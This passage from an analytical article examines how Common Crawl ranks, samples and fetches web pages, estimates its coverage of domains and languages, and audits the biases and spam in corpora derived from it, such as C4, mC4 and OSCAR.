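where $N$ is the number of sites, $L(u)$ is the number of sites that $u$ links to, and $\alpha$ is a constant, often 0.85. The sum covers only sites that link directly to $v$. In the original six-site example, H gets about 3.9 times the minimum PageRank and S about 1.4 times. D splits its contribution between A and S, whereas under harmonic centrality it counts in full for both.

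The choice of measure can greatly change a site's rank. In a 2022 ranking reproduced by Nagel, Stanford University's domain came 78th by harmonic centrality and 337th by PageRank. All 26 .edu domains in his list ranked higher by harmonic centrality than by PageRank.

Common Crawl's main argument for harmonic centrality is that spammers find it harder to manipulate than PageRank. Suppose a spammer sets up 1,000 sites that all link to one target and to nothing else. With $\alpha$ at 0.85, these links alone give the target well over 100 times the average PageRank. They add only 1,000 to its harmonic centrality, which is a small gain in a large graph. In one worldwide crawl from 2015, www.google.com scored about 18 million.

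That figure comes from *BUbiNG* (2016), a paper on a crawler of the same name. The paper compares the top ten sites under different measures in three crawls of about a billion pages each. For British hosts, the PageRank list is mostly sites like slovakiatrade.co.uk and germanytrade.co.uk, while the harmonic centrality list includes the BBC, the National Health Service and the Office for National Statistics. But postcodeof.co.uk ranks first on both, so harmonic centrality offers only partial protection. The evidence is also thin, since each list covers only ten of millions of sites. Boldi and Vigna, who proposed harmonic centrality, also helped develop BUbiNG.

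Spam has remained a problem under the new system. In October 2017, CCBot ran into a spam cluster and fetched 56 million pages from 70,000 domains, about 1.5% of that month's crawl. Links pointed to another 2.5 billion or so subdomains in the cluster. Such clusters use a lot of resources even when they have few pages, because CCBot must look up the address and fetch the robots.txt file of every subdomain.

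Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it crawls per domain. It also looks for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. One example in Nagel's slides, 6suqmv2.site, had almost a million subdomains but ranked about 34 millionth. By contrast, the blogging service wordpress.com had 5.9 million and ranked 18th. Staff also monitor the crawl and intervene by hand when CCBot gets stuck, which Baack describes as an exception to their general policy of not curating content.

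### From known URLs to a fetch list

Common Crawl samples URLs twice, once when it adds them to CrawlDB and again when it draws up a fetch list. It has to sample because a crawl of 3 billion pages contains more than 500 billion links to over 25 billion different URLs. Nagel described the steps in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, replying to Thrush (2022), who wanted to keep a language model up to date by training it on each new snapshot.

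New URLs come from links in the preceding crawl, from sitemaps, and from the exploratory side crawl, which Common Crawl runs just before the main one. In early 2023, the side crawl started from the home pages of about 40 million hosts and domains and ran for nine rounds in a single day. Common Crawl always checks the home pages or sitemaps of top-ranking domains for new URLs, but checks those of lower-ranking domains only sometimes. It then combines the ranking with a random factor to decide which of the URLs it finds to add to CrawlDB.

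Common Crawl deletes a URL from CrawlDB after not coming across it for 13 months. It began removing obsolete entries after CrawlDB reached 17.5 billion URLs at the end of 2017 and updates became too slow and expensive. The page may still be online when its URL is deleted, for example if CCBot no longer fetches the pages that link to it.

The harmonic centrality rank of a domain sets its crawl budget, which limits both sampling and fetching. Nagel gives the limits for 2022:

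| | Top-ranking domains | Domains ranked below 64 million, or new |
|---|---|---|
| URLs per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits change on a logarithmic scale. Most sites stay far below their limits. A limit of 1,000 doesn't affect a local club's 40-page site, but a large, little-known archive could have most of its pages left out.

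The budgets are a compromise between covering more hosts and fetching more pages from each. In 2016, Nagel wrote in Portabella's thread that the web had perhaps a billion hosts, nearly as many as there were pages in a monthly crawl at the time. Fetching one page from every host would have used almost the whole crawl.

CCBot's delay between requests also limits how many pages it can fetch from a host. It waits at least 5 seconds between requests to the same host, and longer if the host returns errors. In a 14-day crawl, that allows at most about 242,000 requests per host, about 1.6 times the 150,000 URLs budgeted for the largest hosts.

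A domain's rank does not indicate which of its pages to fetch. Common Crawl therefore derives a score for each page from the domain's score and the links to the page. When it draws up a fetch list, it adjusts this score for the page's history. In symbols, Nagel's description to Thrush amounts to

$$g=s+a\,t_{\text{fetch}}-b\,t_{\text{seen}}-p$$

where $s$ is the page's score, $t_{\text{fetch}}$ is the number of days since CCBot last fetched it, and $t_{\text{seen}}$ is the number of days since Common Crawl last came across the URL. The constants $a$ and $b$ are small. The penalty $p$ applies if, for example, the page was missing or unchanged at the last attempt. URLs that are new to Common Crawl get a larger bonus.

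Common Crawl skips every URL whose adjusted score $g$ is below a threshold $\theta$. If the other terms are zero, a page with a score $s$ below $\theta$ becomes eligible again after $(\theta-s)/a$ days. A page whose score alone exceeds $\theta$ is eligible every month, so a few prominent pages appear in almost every snapshot. Common Crawl then sorts the remaining URLs of each host and domain by score and drops those beyond the budget.

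The score threshold depends on a monthly quota of pages, according to the engineer whom Baack interviewed. A larger quota lowers the threshold, so the same page could qualify one month but not another, even if neither the page nor the links pointing to it had changed. In early 2023, a fetch list covered about 45 million domains, and CCBot successfully fetched pages from about 35 million of them.

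In *Measuring Crawled Coverage of a Website in Common Crawl*, Common Crawl (2026) explains that CCBot fetches a page less and less often if the page rarely or never changes. This frees capacity for new and frequently updated pages. As a result, a single snapshot can lack a page that CCBot captured earlier and that still counts as fresh. A corpus builder who uses only recent snapshots may therefore miss stable reference pages that are still online and already in the archive.

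Most of these details date from 2022 and 2023, and the limits may have changed since. Paris and colleagues confirm the general design for 2026 and name host budgets, rank thresholds and deletion cut-offs as settings that Common Crawl controls.

### Poorly linked communities

Because rank influences discovery, budgets and page scores, a disadvantage at one stage carries over to the next. Baack argues that this automated process makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. He proposes more curation, for example through crowdsourcing, to improve coverage of languages, regions and perspectives.

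The formula for harmonic centrality supports Baack's concern. If 200 sites link to one another but no outside site links to any of them, none can score more than 199, however useful its pages are. Links from outside would raise their scores, but sites in a language few outsiders read may get few of them. But Baack bases his argument on how the method works rather than on a count of missing sites. A low rank makes a site less likely to be crawled but doesn't exclude it, since even the lowest-ranking domains have a budget of up to 1,000 URLs.

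In the interviews, which took place before Baack published his criticism, Common Crawl's staff said they wanted a crawl that was diverse in language and region. The director defended the limit of about 3 billion pages per crawl, saying that with ten times as many, CCBot would reach lower-ranked pages and "you're going to get more junk".

This is a reasonable argument against simply enlarging the crawl, but the director assumes that the ranking puts sites in roughly the right order, which is what Baack questions. A poorly linked site may be junk, or it may be the best source in a small language. The director offered the connection between low rank and junk as a belief, which Ostendorff has since tested in simulations.

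CCBot's language setting and location also bias the crawl. Nagel points out that CCBot asks websites for US English and operates from a data center in Northern Virginia, so multilingual sites may send it their English version. Sites hosted nearby also respond faster, which favors their content. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges in *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* that its data has always been biased towards English.

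That post introduced the Web Languages Project, which invites speakers of other languages to suggest websites as seeds. It resembles the crowdsourcing Baack had proposed, but started small. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports 266 contributions from 67 people, which added just over 4,700 URLs to the seed list.

### The Arabic seed project

In 2026, the Qatar Computing Research Institute made a much larger contribution of about 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) describes how the two organisations checked them. Ten native speakers each rated 3,000 domains, using 20 articles from each domain, which took about four months. Expert linguists independently rated a tenth of each speaker's domains and sent work back for revision if agreement fell below 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4o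 also rated the domains and labeled their topics.

Common Crawl removed domains that the annotators had marked as low quality or unusable, those that GPT-4o had rejected, and those without topic labels, which seemed to be unreachable. This left 19,001 domains. Common Crawl found language data for 8,772 of them in its three latest snapshots and dropped 801 whose pages contained no detectable Arabic. The final list has 18,200 domains, more than half of which had no language data to check.

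The researchers in Qatar took the list's original domains from 80 Common Crawl archives, so CCBot had already visited every one of them. The seeds can bring CCBot back to neglected sites and lead it to others that they link to, but an Arabic site with no links from these domains or the rest of the crawled web remains as hard to find as before.

The number of donated domains is also small, less than 0.05% of the roughly 40 million home pages from which the side crawl started in 2023. A donated seed helps CCBot discover pages, but nothing in the published rules gives it a larger budget, and the domain's rank still determines how many pages CCBot may fetch. When Common Crawl described the project in July 2026, it had not yet added the domains to its seed list. It expected Arabic content in the archive to grow as CCBot explored the sites connected to them.

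## How much of the web is fetched, from crawl statistics

Most pages in a Common Crawl snapshot come from URLs that CCBot has fetched before. In November 2026, Common Crawl counted 767.9 million new URLs among 2.20 billion pages, or about 35%. The counts in its October and September release notes give shares of about 38% and 27%.

The table adds three earlier snapshots, with figures from Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) and two announcements by Vaughan, one of its engineers: *July 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) and *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2025).

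| Snapshot | Pages | New URLs | Share new | Registered domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.42 billion | 763 million | 32% | 39.0 million |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 636 million | 28% | 36.8 million |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 479 million | 23% | 33.6 million |
| September 2026 | 2.17 billion | 587 million | 27% | 33.2 million |
| October 2026 | 2.16 billion | 830 million | 38% | 34.3 million |
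| November 2026 | 2.20 billion | 768 million | 35% | 34.2 million |

The share of new URLs varies considerably but shows no clear trend. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the number of registered domains fell by about 12% and the number of pages by about 9%. Common Crawl advertises 3 to 5 billion new pages a month on its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, more than the total size of any snapshot in the table.

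Common Crawl repeats pages partly on purpose. According to its statistics page, each snapshot should be a diverse sample on its own and include fresh copies of popular pages, while successive snapshots should together cover more of the web. These aims compete for a limited number of fetches.

The number of new URLs is an inexact measure of new text, because one article can have several addresses and a page at a fixed address, such as a newspaper's home page, can change every day. Common Crawl also compares snapshots by content digests, which are fingerprints that match only if the content is identical. By this measure, the overlap between monthly snapshots is about as small as the 1% error of the estimates. But a changed date or advertisement alters a digest, so the articles themselves may often have stayed the same.

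A single snapshot also understates how much of a site the archive holds. For its own website, Common Crawl found that CrawlDB listed far more pages as fetched than CCBot had fetched in the latest crawl. These counts come from Host Index v2, which was in public testing in July 2026, and they leave out pages that CCBot never discovered. An accurate sitemap gives the total number of pages for some sites, but many sites don't have one.

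### Domains known from links

Measuring a crawl's coverage requires a total to compare it with. For domains, one possible total comes from Common Crawl's web graph, which includes domains that CCBot has seen only in links. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) reports 118.0 million domains. The June snapshot contains pages from 33.6 million domains, about 28% of that number.

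About 74.5 million domains in the graph have no outgoing links. CCBot never crawled many of them, but others returned only errors or link to no other site.

In November 2025, the graph had 100.7 million domains and the snapshot had 36.8 million, so coverage was about 37%. By this measure, coverage fell within a year because CCBot fetched pages from fewer domains while finding links to more. Some of the additional domains may be spam or may no longer exist. The graph itself may also have changed, since the number of links between domains fell from 6.6 billion in Vaughan's announcement to 2.8 billion.

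A domain counts as covered even if CCBot fetched only one page from it. The November 2026 snapshot averages 64 pages per registered domain, so a crawl can cover most domains in a population and still miss most of their pages.

### The urn model

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If they mark 100 fish and 20 of the next 100 they catch are marked, about a fifth of the population is marked, so the lake holds about 500. The method assumes that no fish enter or leave between catches. Web pages appear and disappear all the time, so applying the method to crawls means allowing for turnover.

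Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, allowed for this with an urn model. The urn contains every URL a crawler could reach under its settings. In each round, the crawler draws a random share $c$ of these URLs, called its coverage. A share $\alpha$ of the URLs in the urn survives to the next round, and new ones replace the rest, so the population stays the same size.

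A URL from one crawl is still in the urn $t$ rounds later with probability $\alpha^t$, and the crawler then draws it again with probability $c$. The expected share of the first crawl that reappears in the later one is therefore

$$g(t)=c\,\alpha^t$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, two crawls one round apart share 45% of their URLs, and two crawls five rounds apart share about 30%. Plotting the logarithm of the overlap against time gives a straight line. The line's slope determines $\alpha$, and its value at $t=0$ determines $c$, the overlap expected between two independent crawls made at the same moment.

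Paris, Paris and Baumann fitted this line to 15 crawls of the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites, made between 2013 and 2021. Each crawl started from about 150 universities and stopped after roughly 100 million records. They estimated that a crawl captured 46% of the URLs it could have reached, which implies about 220 million reachable URLs, and that 73% of URLs survive from one year to the next. At that rate, half disappear in about 2.2 years, close to the two years found in earlier research on web pages.

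The line fits the data well, but the coverage estimate could still be wrong. Suppose a crawler always fetches the same tenth of the pages, except those that have disappeared. Every surviving page from one crawl would reappear in the next, so the line would start at 100%, and the coverage estimate would be 100% instead of 10%. A weaker preference for the same pages would raise the estimate by less.

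The paper acknowledges that real crawlers favor well-connected pages, and recommends interpreting the estimate as coverage weighted by the crawler's settings. It measures the crawler's bias by how far each pair of crawls lies from the fitted line. But those distances average to zero, so they cannot reveal a preference that is equally strong in every pair.

In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between six search engines to estimate how many pages search engines could index. Paris, Paris and Baumann recount that a later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, gave an estimate about 2.5 times as large. Common Crawl's ranking similarly makes some pages more likely to be crawled than others.

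### The discovery curve

In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris and colleagues added a second measurement, the discovery curve, which can reveal some of this unevenness. It plots the total number of different URLs or domains found so far against the number of crawls. The curve rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as later crawls repeat more of what earlier ones found.

With $c$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 0.9, for example, 55% of the second crawl and about 35% of the third are new. The share eventually settles at 18% rather than zero because new URLs keep entering the urn.

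The long-run share follows from a simple balance. Let $\nu$ be the share of the urn that the crawler has never fetched. A crawl reduces this to $(1-c)\nu$. Turnover then keeps a share $\alpha$ of those URLs and adds $1-\alpha$ in new ones. In the long run the two effects cancel out, so $\nu=\alpha(1-c)\nu+1-\alpha$, which gives

$$\nu=\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha(1-c)}$$

Because the crawler draws at random, $\nu$ is also the share of each crawl that is new. The formula shows why counts of new URLs alone cannot reveal coverage. A share of one third, roughly what Common Crawl reported for autumn 2026, would result if each month CCBot fetched the whole population and a third of it were replaced, or if CCBot fetched a tenth of the population and about 5% were replaced.

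The overlap formula and the discovery curve use the same $c$ and $\alpha$, so fitting either measurement would give the same values if every item in the urn had the same chance of surviving and the same chance of being fetched. Paris and colleagues compared the fits for the registered domains in 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025. They chose domains because Common Crawl's ranking and page budgets apply at that level.

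Fitting the overlaps gave a higher survival rate and higher coverage than fitting the discovery curve, because a single survival rate cannot describe both long-lived domains that CCBot fetches regularly and domains that come and go or that CCBot reaches only occasionally. The long-lived domains make up most of the overlaps, especially between crawls far apart, and make the population look stable. Most new discoveries are from the other group, which makes the population look more changeable.

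### A permanent core and a changing shell

To repair the model, Paris and colleagues split the population into two parts. A share $\kappa$ (kappa) forms a core of domains that never disappear and that CCBot fetches in every crawl. The other domains form a shell, and $c$ and $\alpha$ now describe only the shell. The overlap formula becomes

$$g(t)=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,c\,\alpha^t$$

As the gap between two crawls grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the overlap levels off at $\kappa$.

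With this change, Common Crawl's core is about 0.4 of the domain population for 2020 to 2025 by both measurements. The paper reports domain coverage of about 0.78. If this is the shell's coverage, each snapshot includes about 87% of the eligible domains ($0.4+0.6\times0.78\approx0.87$). The core then makes up about 46% of the domains in a snapshot, more than its share of the population, because CCBot never misses a core domain. A corpus builder who adds another snapshot from the same period would get pages from all the core domains again, though not necessarily the same pages.

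Paris and colleagues also applied the model to the German Academic Web, using URLs instead of domains. They found a core of 0.06, with $\alpha$ at 0.62 and $c$ at 0.51. The expected overlap after one round is

$$g(1)=0.06+0.94\times0.51\times0.62\approx0.36$$

and the core's share of a crawl is

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06+0.94\times0.51}\approx0.11$$

So the core fills about 11% of a crawl, although it makes up only 6% of the population. Common Crawl's much larger core does not show that its crawler is more repetitive. A domain can last for decades while its pages are added and removed, so a core of domains will normally be larger than a core of URLs.

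The paper defines $\alpha$ per round, and the German crawls were half a year apart, so the fitted value should be a half-yearly rate, but it makes more sense as a yearly one. If the rate is yearly, the new formula gives overlaps of 0.36 after one year and 0.17 after three, close to the 0.34 and 0.18 from the earlier model. If it is half-yearly, the formula gives only 0.24 after one year.

The paper's formulas are also inconsistent. The paper measures overlap as a share of one crawl, so after a long gap the overlap should level off at the core's share of a crawl, which is 11% in the German case. The published formula uses the core's share of the population, which is 6%. Correcting this raises the expected overlap after one round from 0.36 to 0.39.

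For Common Crawl, the correction mainly affects the interpretation of the 0.4. If 0.4 is the core's share of a snapshot, the core makes up about a third of eligible domains. Coverage of eligible domains hardly changes, at about 86%.

### Which domains count as eligible

The coverage of 86 or 87% applies only to domains that Common Crawl's crawler could reach under its own rules. The July 2025 snapshot contained 39 million domains, which at this coverage implies about 45 million eligible ones. Nagel's slides gave about the same number for the domains on a fetch list in early 2023. The web graph of July 2026 has more than twice as many domains. This estimate therefore seems to include roughly the domains that Common Crawl already tries to fetch and to leave out most of those it knows only from links.

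The survival rate also depends on the crawler. If CCBot permanently stops fetching a domain that is still online, the model counts the domain as gone. If CCBot returns after a few months, the model counts the domain either as one that survived unseen or as a new one, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

Similarly, a domain may belong to the core because it is stable and widely linked, or because Common Crawl's ranking keeps favoring it. Paris and colleagues suggest that $c$ mainly reflects the crawler's policy, $\alpha$ mainly reflects the web, and $\kappa$ reflects both. They call this a conjecture, since testing it would require changing the policy while the web stayed the same, or keeping the policy the same while the web changed.

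The repaired model still does not fully fit. The overlaps and the discovery curve give different values for the shell's coverage, which suggests that domains within the shell also differ widely in how often CCBot fetches them. The paper proposes replacing the single core with a measure that varies by a domain's rank. Until that is done, 0.78 is best read as a rough average.

Common Crawl's own staff wrote the paper, but the counts behind the discovery curve are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. A more serious limitation is that the method uses only the crawler's own output. It cannot detect a group of websites that CCBot has never reached, however large.

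### Shares of national registries

Registries for national domains such as .de keep counts of registered domains that are independent of Common Crawl. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, a study of AI opt-outs in five countries, Lawenda (2026) compared these counts with the domains in Common Crawl's snapshots from July to September 2026. The three snapshots together contained 13.4% of registered domains under .de (Germany), 18.3% under .hu (Hungary), 22.7% under .cz (Czech Republic) and 23.7% under .sk (Slovakia).

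The share for Poland's .pl was 31.0%, but Lawenda had extended the Polish list using nine earlier crawls and domains found by following links. The higher figure therefore does not show that Common Crawl covers Poland better than the other countries.

These shares are far below 87% because a registry counts every registered domain, including those without a website. Slovakia's registry publishes its full list of 493,505 domains, so Lawenda could check how much this matters by drawing a random sample of 10,000. Of the sampled domains, 2,254 were on the Common Crawl list.

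When Lawenda tried to reach the sampled Slovak domains, 7,787 responded to at least one request. Common Crawl had recorded 2,010 of these, or about 26%, which is only slightly more than the 23% it had recorded of the whole sample, so dead domains explain little of the gap. Fewer than 3% of the missing sites that responded block CCBot, so opt-outs also explain little of it.

A domain that answers may still have little or nothing to read, because it redirects to another domain or shows only a placeholder page from the company that registered it. Using the servers that handle the domains' addresses, Lawenda identified 40 reachable domains in the sample as parked, meaning registered but not in use. This method misses placeholder pages hosted by ordinary registrars, so the sample gives a good estimate of how many Slovak domains Common Crawl lacks but not of how much text they contain.

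## Which sites, countries and languages the corpora hold, from content audits

When an audit finds too much or too little of something in a finished corpus, the crawler or a filter may be the cause. Comparing the corpus with the raw archive can show which, as can a sudden change in the archive after Common Crawl altered its crawling.

### Country domains

Common Crawl publishes yearly shares of pages by top-level domain, the last part of a host name. From January to March 2026, .com supplied 41.9% of pages, followed by .org (5.5%), .ru (4.6%), .de (4.4%), .net (3.1%) and .jp (2.5%). The table gives these shares for selected years, with country domains grouped by continent.

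| Year | .com and .net | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa | .uk alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61.3% | 22.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| 2015 | 76.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| 2018 | 54.5% | 25.8% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| 2021 | 47.9% | 29.2% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 50.0% | 28.2% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2024 | 47.0% | 28.8% | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
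| 2026 (to March) | 45.0% | 29.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Domains are only a rough guide to where text comes from, since people anywhere can register a .com address. But some of the changes are too sudden to reflect changes in the web itself. The European share fell from 22.8% in 2012 to 6.0% in 2013, the year Common Crawl switched crawlers and began to rely on URL lists from blekko. It returned to 21.5% in 2017, when Common Crawl switched to harmonic centrality. Corpora that use the snapshots in between, such as Dolma 3, contain a more American selection of pages because of the crawl, not because of filtering.

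The .uk share dipped because a faulty exclusion list blocked addresses ending in co.uk, com.br, com.au and 20 similar suffixes from 22 September 2022 to 27 October 2023, according to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*. In 2023 the .uk share was about two-thirds below the average of 2021 and 2024. The shares of Brazil's .br and Australia's .au fell by similar proportions.

The error affected snapshots from CC-MAIN-2022-40 to CC-MAIN-2023-40. A corpus that pools many years of snapshots can still contain a British company's page from an earlier or later one, but not co.uk pages that existed only during those 13 months.

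The number of pages per site also differs between top-level domains. In Common Crawl's figures for March 2025, the average registered domain had 470 pages under .gov, 278 under .edu, 54 under .com and 31 under China's .cn. Part of the difference is that universities and government agencies have large websites. They also attract many links, and well-linked domains get larger crawl budgets. Nigeria's .ng supplied 0.06% of URLs and Pakistan's .pk 0.09%, both less than Estonia's .ee at 0.15%.

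### The largest sites

No single site makes up a large share of the archive. In the December 2025 snapshot, the ten largest registered domains together supplied only 1.6% of pages. The largest was Google's blogging service blogspot.com, with 19.4 million pages, or 0.89% of the total. Wikipedia came second with 4.3 million. The next five were wordpress.org, google.com, the fan-wiki host Fandom, the trading site Made-in-China and the European Union's europa.eu, with 1.3 to 1.9 million pages each.

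A site's size in the archive is a poor measure of its importance. Two library-catalogue services, spydus.co.uk and noblenet.org, each had more than 460,000 pages, over twice as many as amazon.com. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt and tries not to overload servers. Facebook, for example, has long blocked CCBot.

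CCBot's delay between requests limits it to about 242,000 pages per host in a 14-day crawl. It can therefore fetch at most 2.4% of a host with ten million pages, however high the site ranks. But the delay applies to each host separately, which helps to explain blogspot.com's lead. Its pages came from 243,824 hosts, averaging 79 pages each, so the delay hardly limited it.

Filters can reverse these proportions, as when RefinedWeb's builders blocked Wikipedia.

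### English and the popular web

About 45% of the text records in Common Crawl are in English and 5% in Chinese, according to *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used the first language label that Common Crawl attaches to each record. Counting by country domain would have given a much lower share for Chinese, since .cn supplied only about 1% of URLs in March 2025.

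Whether 45% is too much English depends on what it is compared with. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a random sample of one billion tokens from CC-MAIN-2025-38 with the million websites that Chrome users visit most. The archive resembled those websites in language and topic, except that it had less adult content and more German. English was the main language of 50.5% of those websites. W3Techs, which tracks the languages of websites, gave a similar figure of 49.5% for August 2026.

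OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, updated in April 2026, gives a very different estimate for the whole web, with 20.1% of pages in English and 19.0% in Chinese. Part of the disagreement comes from how one counts multilingual sites. For its own list of a million popular sites, OBDILCI reports 21.8% English and an average of three language versions per site. If 21.8% is the English share of all versions, about 65% of those sites have an English version, and English could still be the main language of half of them.

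Counting versions doesn't explain the whole gap. OBDILCI's average for the entire web is 1.6 versions per site, so by the same reasoning only about 32% of all sites would have an English version. OBDILCI attributes the difference between its two populations to a strong bias towards European languages in lists of popular sites. Its figures for the whole web are partly estimates, so they aren't conclusive either. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding is therefore good evidence that the archive resembles the popular web, but much weaker evidence that it resembles the rest.

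Baack notes that part of the English share comes from multilingual sites that send their English version to a crawler based in the United States. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, which works out to 1.6 language versions per site across all sites. If every site gave CCBot only one version, the crawler would miss 0.6 of every 1.6 versions, or about 38%. The true loss must be smaller than this rough upper limit, because many sites put each language at its own address, where CCBot can find it through links.

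### Scarce languages and wrong labels

Small languages are almost invisible in a comparison of overall shares. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report, lists page shares from Common Crawl's statistics for August 2026 and counts 122 language codes that each have less than 0.1% of pages. Some belong to extinct or invented languages, but Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%.

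At that share, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's billion tokens would include roughly 46,000 tokens of Amharic, less than a short novel. Their conclusion would be the same if Amharic's share of the archive were half or twice its share of the web.

These languages could have low shares even if CCBot overlooks none of their sites. Their speakers may write online mostly in another language, or in apps that no crawler can enter. Seed lists, like the one for Arabic, help only where there are sites that the crawler has missed. The language labels may also be wrong, in which case the archive contains more text in a language than the statistics suggest.

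*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often web text is labelled with the wrong language. Common Crawl staff led the project, which took documents from two Common Crawl snapshots and an existing multilingual corpus. More than 80 volunteers, most of them language researchers, marked the passages written in languages they knew, producing a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties.

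The researchers then ran eight language identifiers on the lines and calculated an F1 score for each language. The score combines precision (the share of lines given a language's label that are in that language) with recall (the share of lines in a language that get the right label), and 100 is perfect. The best identifier, GlotLID, averaged 60.4 across all 109 varieties. It scored 94.2 on FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences.

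CLD2, the identifier that Common Crawl uses for its labels, scored 49.5. It averaged 79.3 on the 68 of 109 varieties it supports and scored zero on the rest ($79.3\times68/109\approx49.5$), so its low overall score comes largely from languages it does not support. A page in one of those languages gets another language's label or none, so a corpus builder who selects pages by label will miss it, even though CCBot fetched it.

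False positives do the most damage to small languages. Suppose a language makes up 0.0046% of a snapshot of 2.2 billion pages, or about 101,000 pages. Across 1,351 languages, GlotLID wrongly assigns a given label to an average of 0.006% of the lines in other languages. If pages were mislabelled at that rate, about 132,000 would be wrongly added to this language's collection. Even if GlotLID recognised every genuine page, more than half of the collection would be in the wrong language. Amharic itself would probably have fewer false positives because few other languages use its script.

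The study may understate how much text goes missing, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to rely on existing language identifiers to find candidate documents in rare languages. Text that none of them recognised never reached the volunteers. During the project's hackathons, some volunteers had few documents to mark because the identifiers had found little in their language.

### What filters removed from C4

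Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), two years after Google built it. They studied where its text came from, what it contained and what the filters had removed. They found a surprising amount of text from patents and US military websites, as well as machine-translated text and questions from benchmark tests. Training on those questions can raise a model's scores on the tests.

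The military text in C4 probably reflects what Common Crawl collected more than how C4 filtered it. Even in December 2025, the US Air Force's af.mil was the 35th-largest domain in the archive, with 487,000 pages. C4's rules probably removed few such pages, because they tend to consist of complete English sentences without obscene words.

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list of obscene words disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. The filter is responsible, because CCBot had already fetched the text. Baack describes the list as focused on pornography and notes that it also removes harmless content from LGBTQIA+ communities. A support group's page can use the same words as a pornographic site, and a filter that only matches words removes both.

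Language filters can also affect some groups of English speakers more than others. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite earlier research in which language identifiers performed worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties of English. C4 had a much stricter threshold for English than the later corpora, so it probably removed more non-standard English. The thresholds are hard to compare, though, because the corpora used different identifiers.

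Dodge and colleagues studied one corpus and its filters. *AboutMe* (2024) examines a range of filters for English pretraining data. It uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to compare how the filters treat sites about, say, law, pets, fashion or yoga, but it cannot show which website owners the crawler missed.

### Spam in Chinese text

Chinese corpora may need heavy filtering. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, researchers reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of these phrases in 11 open corpora and in six Common Crawl snapshots, one from each February from 2021 to 2026.

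Zhang and colleagues' method relies on byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a model's vocabulary. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair, so a phrase that thousands of spam pages repeat becomes one token. They built such a vocabulary from a small sample of each corpus and counted the tokens. A language model then sorted the tokens into six categories using web search results. It correctly classified 97% of the tokens that experts had labeled.

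The table gives some of their results. "Pollution" is their term for everything outside the normal category. OSCAR, mC4, CulturaX and ChineseWebText all derive from Common Crawl.

| Chinese text | All pollution | Adult | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, February 2021 | 35.4% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| Common Crawl, February 2023 | 62.9% | 55.9% | 0.5% |
| Common Crawl, February 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
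| Common Crawl, February 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% | 0.2% |
| OSCAR | 83.4% | 76.1% | 0.6% |
| mC4 | 25.4% | 0.3% | 23.2% |
| CulturaX | 3.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ChineseWebText, full | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| ChineseWebText, cleaner part | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot is adult content, counting only tokens of at least three Chinese characters. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, while repeated spam phrases readily form long tokens, so the adult share of all Chinese text is probably much lower. The figure also includes phrases such as "watch online" and the name of a popular video game, which can appear on ordinary pages.

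The comparison between rows is more reliable because the method was the same throughout. The spam is already in the archive, and corpus builders remove different amounts of it. OSCAR, which its makers intended as raw material, keeps nearly all the spam. CulturaX combines text from OSCAR and mC4 but is far cleaner than either because of further filtering by URL and text quality.

mC4, Google's extension of C4's filtering recipe to other languages, has almost no adult content, but 23% of it is gambling content, far more than in any of the raw snapshots. Removing adult content increases gambling's share of what remains, but only modestly. In the 2021 snapshot, removing all of it would raise gambling from 5.3% to about 7%, so most of mC4's 23% must have another cause, perhaps the particular snapshots Google used.

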